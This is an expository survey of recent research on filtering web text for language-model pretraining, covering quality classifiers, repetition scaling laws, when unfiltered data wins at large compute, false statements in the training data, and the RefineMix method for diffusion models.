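Most filters combine simple rules with a trained classifier. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied five common filters to a random sample of Common Crawl and measured how much text each one kept:

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two common words such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
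| Repetition | Documents without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Documents that a language classifier recognises as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass all three filters and some similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | The best RefinedWeb documents, without duplicates | 2.1% |

The filters follow the recipes of RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline, two public datasets. The English filter alone removes nearly three quarters of the tokens, so much of the discarded text may be good writing in other languages.

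DCLM-Baseline picks the best documents with a quality classifier. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe how such classifiers usually work:

1. Collect a small set of trusted documents. For DCLM-Baseline, these were explanations from a Reddit forum and a set of instructions with answers.
2. Convert the trusted documents and an equal number of ordinary web documents into vectors.
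3. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.
4. Score every web document by how likely the classifier thinks it is to be a trusted one, and keep the top few per cent.

These filters are still in use. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model that gets about 80% of its training text from two filtered web datasets, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu. Its developers kept only about a quarter of FineWeb-Edu, the documents with the highest scores for educational value.

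Filtering saves a lot of computation. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ranked documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained on the top 10%. This matched the benchmark scores from training on all the documents, using about a fifth of the compute. Filtering with the DCLM-Baseline classifier took about two fifths. All the documents had already passed the RefinedWeb rules, so these savings come only from the last stage of filtering.

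### Repeated data lose their value

A strict filter leaves so little data that a long training run has to repeat it. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* using CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. Their pool contained 128 million image-caption pairs from the web. LAION's popular filter keeps the 10% of pairs whose image and caption match best according to an earlier CLIP model.

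When models trained on 128 million samples, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points. Beyond about 450 million samples, the unfiltered pool gave better results. By then, a model trained on the filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times, compared with three or four times for the unfiltered data.

To predict where such crossings occur, they used a scaling law, a formula for how the error $y$ falls with the number of training samples $n$:

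$$y = a\,n^{b} + d$$

Here $d$ is the error that remains however much data the model trains on, and $b$ is a negative number that measures how useful the data are. Doubling $n$ multiplies the error above $d$ by $2^b$. For the best tenth of the pool, $b$ was −0.18, so doubling the data removes about 12% of that error. For the fourth-best tenth, $b$ was −0.10, so doubling removes about 7%.

Repetition moves $b$ towards zero. After $k$ earlier passes through the data, its value is

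$$b_{k+1} = b\left(\tfrac12\right)^{k/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the number of passes that halves it. If $\tau$ is 4, for example, the best tenth starts at −0.18 and reaches −0.09 by the fifth pass. New samples from the fourth-best tenth, at −0.10, are then more useful. The curves that Goyal and colleagues fitted to their data cross at about this point.

For a mixture of several tenths, Goyal and colleagues average the values of $b$ and multiply $\tau$ by the number of tenths. The half-life grows because CLIP training compares each pair with others, and a larger pool offers more comparisons. The formula predicted that keeping the top 10% is best for up to 100 million training samples, the top 20% for 100 to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. Test runs agreed well with the predicted curves. They don't know whether the fitted values would hold for a pool a hundred times larger.

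In language models, the best threshold may depend on compute even without repetition. Mizrahi and colleagues found that the best percentage of text to keep was roughly

$$4\times10^{-5}\times C^{0.25}$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. This gives 4% at $10^{20}$ operations and 22% at $10^{23}$. They tested only four percentages, and the largest models in their scaling experiments used about $6\times10^{21}$ operations, so the upper end is an extrapolation. Nait Saada and colleagues looked for the same trend with ordinary quality classifiers and found nothing clear once they allowed for noise.

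The number of passes through the filtered text also matters. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that up to 10 passes through strictly filtered text can beat one pass through a set 10 times larger. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), one pass through unfiltered text beat 32 passes through strictly filtered text. The two results are compatible if the filtered text loses its advantage between 10 and 32 passes. The second paper adds that a moderate filter would probably do better than either extreme.

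### When unfiltered text wins

Mohri and colleagues asked which dataset gives the best model if compute is no object. They compared datasets by the lowest loss that any model size $M$ and training length $N$ can reach:

$$L^*(D) = \min_{M,N}\ \ell(D, M, N)$$

They drew 670 million tokens at random from a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl and made five smaller sets by applying the filters in the table above. They then trained models of different sizes on each set, for anywhere from a few steps to many passes through the data. They averaged the test loss over three collections of fairly clean text. This should have favoured the filters, since the test text resembles what they keep.

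Unfiltered text went from the worst choice to the best as compute increased. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, had a higher loss with unfiltered text than with any of the four looser filters, even after 100 billion training tokens. For models with at least 330 million parameters, unfiltered text gave a lower loss than all five filters once training was long enough, and larger models reached this point earlier. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with a billion parameters trained on unfiltered text.

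The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which a large model soon memorises, so it may have done worse because there was too little text. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million filtered tokens, and training on the unfiltered text still gave better results. The amounts of text were still unequal, but a strict filter always leaves much less text than it started with.

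Extra samples are most useful when good ones are scarce, as in the two-class example. In that example, too many OOD samples eventually hurt performance, but with web data a large enough model could make use of the whole pool.

### Adding junk on purpose

To find out how much junk a model can tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds to the unfiltered sample: nonsense words of three to eight random letters, and additional web documents with their words in random order.

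The smallest model did worse with any amount of either. The random strings hurt larger models less, as one would expect if the models learn to recognise and ignore nonsense.

After about 11 billion training tokens, a model with 330 million parameters had a lower loss with the shuffled documents than without them. The exception was the largest amount, eight times as much shuffled text as normal text, but the loss there was still falling when training stopped. The shuffled documents were not in the original sample, so they contained new information. A shuffled page about France still shows that "Paris" and "France" occur together. The result therefore means only that a large model can learn something from very poor text, not that disorder itself is useful.

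The benefit disappeared for the first token of a document. No earlier words indicate whether the document is shuffled, so the model's prediction has to be a compromise between shuffled and unshuffled documents. A few words later, the model can distinguish the two, and its prediction no longer has to be a compromise.

### Why spare capacity helps

Mohri and colleagues explain the effect of model size with a simple linear model. The data come from $k$ tasks, such as continuing an article and continuing a list of codes. Inputs from different tasks lie in perpendicular directions, so an input always shows which task it belongs to. The model predicts by multiplying the input by a matrix of rank $r$, which limits it to $r$ independent patterns. Its lowest possible expected error is

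$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho}\sigma_j^2 + \text{noise}$$

where $\rho$ is the number of patterns in the data and $\sigma_j^2$ measures the importance of the $j$-th one, from largest to smallest. A pattern is more important if it is stronger or more common.

Suppose 30% of the text is useful and 70% is junk, each type has one pattern of strength 1, and the two patterns require unrelated outputs. The useful pattern then has importance 0.3 and the junk pattern 0.7. A rank-1 model stores the junk pattern because it is more common, which leaves an error of 0.3, all on the useful text. Removing the junk would eliminate this error. A rank-2 model stores both patterns, so the junk adds no error.

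This fits the experiments in which small models needed a filter and large ones did not. However, the formula assumes unlimited data, so it can explain why junk stops doing harm but not why it sometimes helps. It also assumes that inputs identify their task, so it does not support training on false statements.

### From a small sample to all of Common Crawl

The larger the pool, the larger a model must be to do better with unfiltered text than with filtered text. Trained on unfiltered text, a model with a billion parameters beat the best RefinedWeb result after about one pass through the 670-million-token pool, three passes through a pool of 2 billion tokens, and ten passes through one of 10 billion. A model with 80 million parameters did so with the smallest pool but not with the largest.

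Mohri and colleagues used these crossing points to estimate how much compute all 240 trillion tokens would require. They fitted two curves, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes through the data. Both gave about $10^{30}$ operations, but the two assumptions describe very different models, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Training takes about $6MN$ operations for $M$ parameters and $N$ tokens. At $10^{30}$ operations, four passes would therefore mean a model with about 170 trillion parameters, while 600 tokens per parameter would mean about 17 trillion parameters and some 40 passes.

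According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about $5\times10^{26}$ operations. The projected requirement is 2,000 times higher. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the gap would take almost five years to close. Until then, Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important.

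The projection is uncertain because it extends the results to a pool 24,000 times larger than any tested. A pool of that size also contains more duplicates. The experiments used only dense models, which use every parameter for every prediction. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* found that these overfit more to repeated text. Finally, the projection compares unfiltered text only with RefinedWeb. Another filter, perhaps one that removes only the worst text, could still be better than none.

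### False statements

Extra capacity doesn't help when the training data contains two different answers to the same question. False statements give the model a wrong answer to learn, unlike the unknown facts in fine-tuning, which were true. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if that claim appears often enough in its training data.

They also describe when a filter helps in such cases. In their formula, a model answers by a vote among the training documents most similar to the question. Let $P$ be the correct answer's share of that vote. Let $R$ be the fraction of wrong documents that the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of correct ones it keeps. Filtering then lowers the loss on the question by

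$$-\ln\left[P + (1-P)R\right]$$

which is positive only if $R$ is below 1. Suppose a filter keeps 1% of the wrong documents and 2% of the correct ones, so $R$ is 0.5. If half the vote was correct, the loss falls by 0.29, but if 90% was correct, it falls by only 0.05. A filter that judges style could also favour well-written falsehoods. If it keeps 2% of the wrong documents and 1% of the correct ones, the loss rises by about 0.10 in the second case.

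Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions and had GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI language model, judge them to see how common false statements are. For medical genetics, an average of 2.8 documents supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. For world religions, the figures were 5.9 and 0. They chose subjects with rare keywords, which makes the relevant documents easier to find but may avoid the topics that attract the most misinformation.

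Some developers filter web data for truth. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a model whose developers ran a misinformation classifier even on websites they had already selected for quality.

### Better benchmark scores without a lower loss

Mohri and colleagues mainly measured loss on clean text, but quality filters are usually meant to raise benchmark scores. The study by Nait Saada and colleagues, which first appeared in October 2025, shows that loss on clean text and benchmark scores don't always improve together.

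One study trained models with 350 million parameters on different shares of a large web collection, chosen by a quality classifier, with enough text in each share to avoid repetition. With most sets of trusted documents, stricter filtering raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. However, as filtering became stricter, the loss on the trusted documents first fell and then rose. With two of the sets, the strictest filters gave a higher loss on the trusted documents than no filter.

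The reason lies in what the classifier measures. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of both kinds gives a document the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{HQ}(x)}{p_{HQ}(x)+p_{LQ}(x)}$$

where $p_{HQ}$ and $p_{LQ}$ are its probabilities in the trusted set and in the web collection. Suppose one kind of document makes up 2% of both. Its score is 0.5. Another kind makes up 0.5% of the trusted set but only 0.05% of the web, so its score is 0.91. The filter prefers the second kind, although the first is four times as common in the trusted set. It selects documents that are unlike the rest of the web, and these resemble only part of the trusted set.

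To confirm this, Nait Saada and colleagues split one trusted set into ten parts by score. Stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the highest-scoring part and sharply raised it on the lowest-scoring part. The highest-scoring part was also the most similar to the ARC-Easy questions, which explains why accuracy improved.

Importance sampling selects web text in proportion to how common its kind is in the trusted set. When the trusted set was a broad set of instructions and answers, this method gave a lower loss on the trusted text than the quality classifier did, but less accurate answers. Another test used a trusted set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it reached 50.1% accuracy, while one trained on web text chosen by a classifier for that set reached 53.8%.

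Classifier scores and benchmark scores can also mislead developers. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, found that very strict filtering could make a model worse at a wide range of tasks, and suspected that the classifier's score stops being a good measure of quality when developers filter too strictly on it. Mizrahi and colleagues found a similar problem when selecting text to match ten common benchmarks. This gave the best average on those ten (66.5, compared with 64.8 for the DCLM-Baseline classifier) but a lower average on 39 others (44.2, compared with 46.3).

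A model trained on unfiltered text could therefore reach a lower loss than one trained on filtered text, yet do worse on the tasks people care about. Mohri and colleagues did test three easy benchmarks and saw roughly the same trends as for the loss, but the results were noisy.

### A comparison at fixed compute and fixed data

In *Curió-Edu 7B*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) tested whether a small selected dataset can beat a much larger one when a model learns a new language. They continued pretraining two existing models, with 7 billion and 1.1 billion parameters, on Portuguese web text. They compared the full corpus of 100 billion tokens with a subset of 10 billion, taken from documents that a classifier had scored highly for educational or scientific content. They trained on the subset for two passes.

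They compared the models in two ways. At fixed compute, both versions trained on 20 billion tokens. At fixed data, each version could use all the text available to it, so the full-corpus version trained five times longer. The table gives the average scores on more than 40 Portuguese tasks:

| Model and comparison | Full corpus | Educational subset |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, fixed compute | 32.88 | 37.57 |
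| 7 billion parameters, fixed data | 34.61 | 37.57 |
| 1.1 billion parameters, fixed compute | 13.01 | 13.70 |
| 1.1 billion parameters, fixed data | 14.40 | 13.70 |

For the larger model, the subset was better at both fixed compute and fixed data. For the smaller model, it was slightly better at fixed compute but slightly worse at fixed data. Almeida and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more from selected text, which seems to contradict the finding that small models are the ones that need a filter.

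The two studies tested different things, though. The full Portuguese corpus had already been extensively cleaned, so the classifier selected by topic more than it removed junk. The larger model gained most on exams and general knowledge, which suit educational text. It also made only one pass through the full corpus, whereas the unfiltered text in the experiments of Mohri and colleagues sometimes needed many passes to outperform filtered text. And the smaller model's scores were so low that differences of 0.7 points mean little. The comparison still shows that at ordinary training budgets, a filter that suits the tasks can be worth more than five times as much training.

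### Using off-target text in part of training

Filtering keeps or removes a document for all of training. In *Ambient Discrete Diffusion*, Kleutgens, Tec and colleagues (2026) instead use off-target text in only one part of training. Their method, RefineMix, is for diffusion language models, which learn to restore hidden tokens in a text. These models generate text by starting with every token hidden and filling them in over many steps.

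Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random noise level between 0 and 1, which determines how many tokens to hide.
2. If it is above a cutoff, choose a target document. If it is below the cutoff, choose an off-target document with probability $\lambda$ and a target document otherwise.
3. Hide tokens at random according to the noise level.
4. Train the model to predict the hidden tokens.

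A model can learn to complete sentences from either target or off-target data when most of the text is visible, because the visible words already establish the subject. When nearly all the text is hidden, the model's predictions determine the subject, and off-target data would teach it the wrong ones. In one test, a model trained on a 90% off-target mixture at all noise levels wrote off-target text about 90% of the time when it started with no visible words. Revealing about four words typical of the target was enough to keep its text on the target subject.

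This is the same condition that decided whether shuffled documents did harm. Off-target text is safe where the visible words show what kind of text it is. Kleutgens and colleagues make this precise for an ideal model and two sources that have no documents in common. The probability of writing an off-target document is

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,C$$

where $C$ is the average probability that the best possible classifier gives to "target" for an off-target document at the cutoff. With $\lambda=0.9$ and $C=0.001$, the model would write off-target text 0.9% of the time.

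The benefit comes from having more samples for learning what the two sources share. With 1,000 target documents, 100,000 off-target ones and $\lambda=0.9$, the effective sample size for this shared part is about 55,000. This assumes that off-target documents are as useful as target ones for learning grammar and spelling, which may be too optimistic. The theory also predicts that the best cutoff rises as target data become scarcer.

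RefineMix was tested on five pairs of text sources, starting from a model already trained on the off-target source. It lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by up to 9% compared with fine-tuning on the target alone, but gave no gain for patents and news, the least similar pair. With pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters, the improvement was 2 to 5% on medical case reports and chemistry abstracts, and close to zero on computer-checked mathematics.

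The largest gain was in protein design, where the target was a family of enzymes with only 197 training examples and the off-target data were other proteins. A generated protein counted as a success if software predicted that it belonged to the family and would fold properly, and it was not a near-copy of a training example. The success rate was 63.3% with RefineMix, 35.8% with fine-tuning and 32.9% with mixing at all noise levels. Real members of the family passed the same tests 75.1% of the time.

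For images, earlier diffusion methods mostly do the reverse and use imperfect data at high noise levels. Noise soon hides the fine detail that distinguishes a blurred photograph from a sharp one, but a single visible word can still reveal the subject of a text. The right cutoff ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 across the five text pairs, and finding it requires either trying several values or training two additional models.
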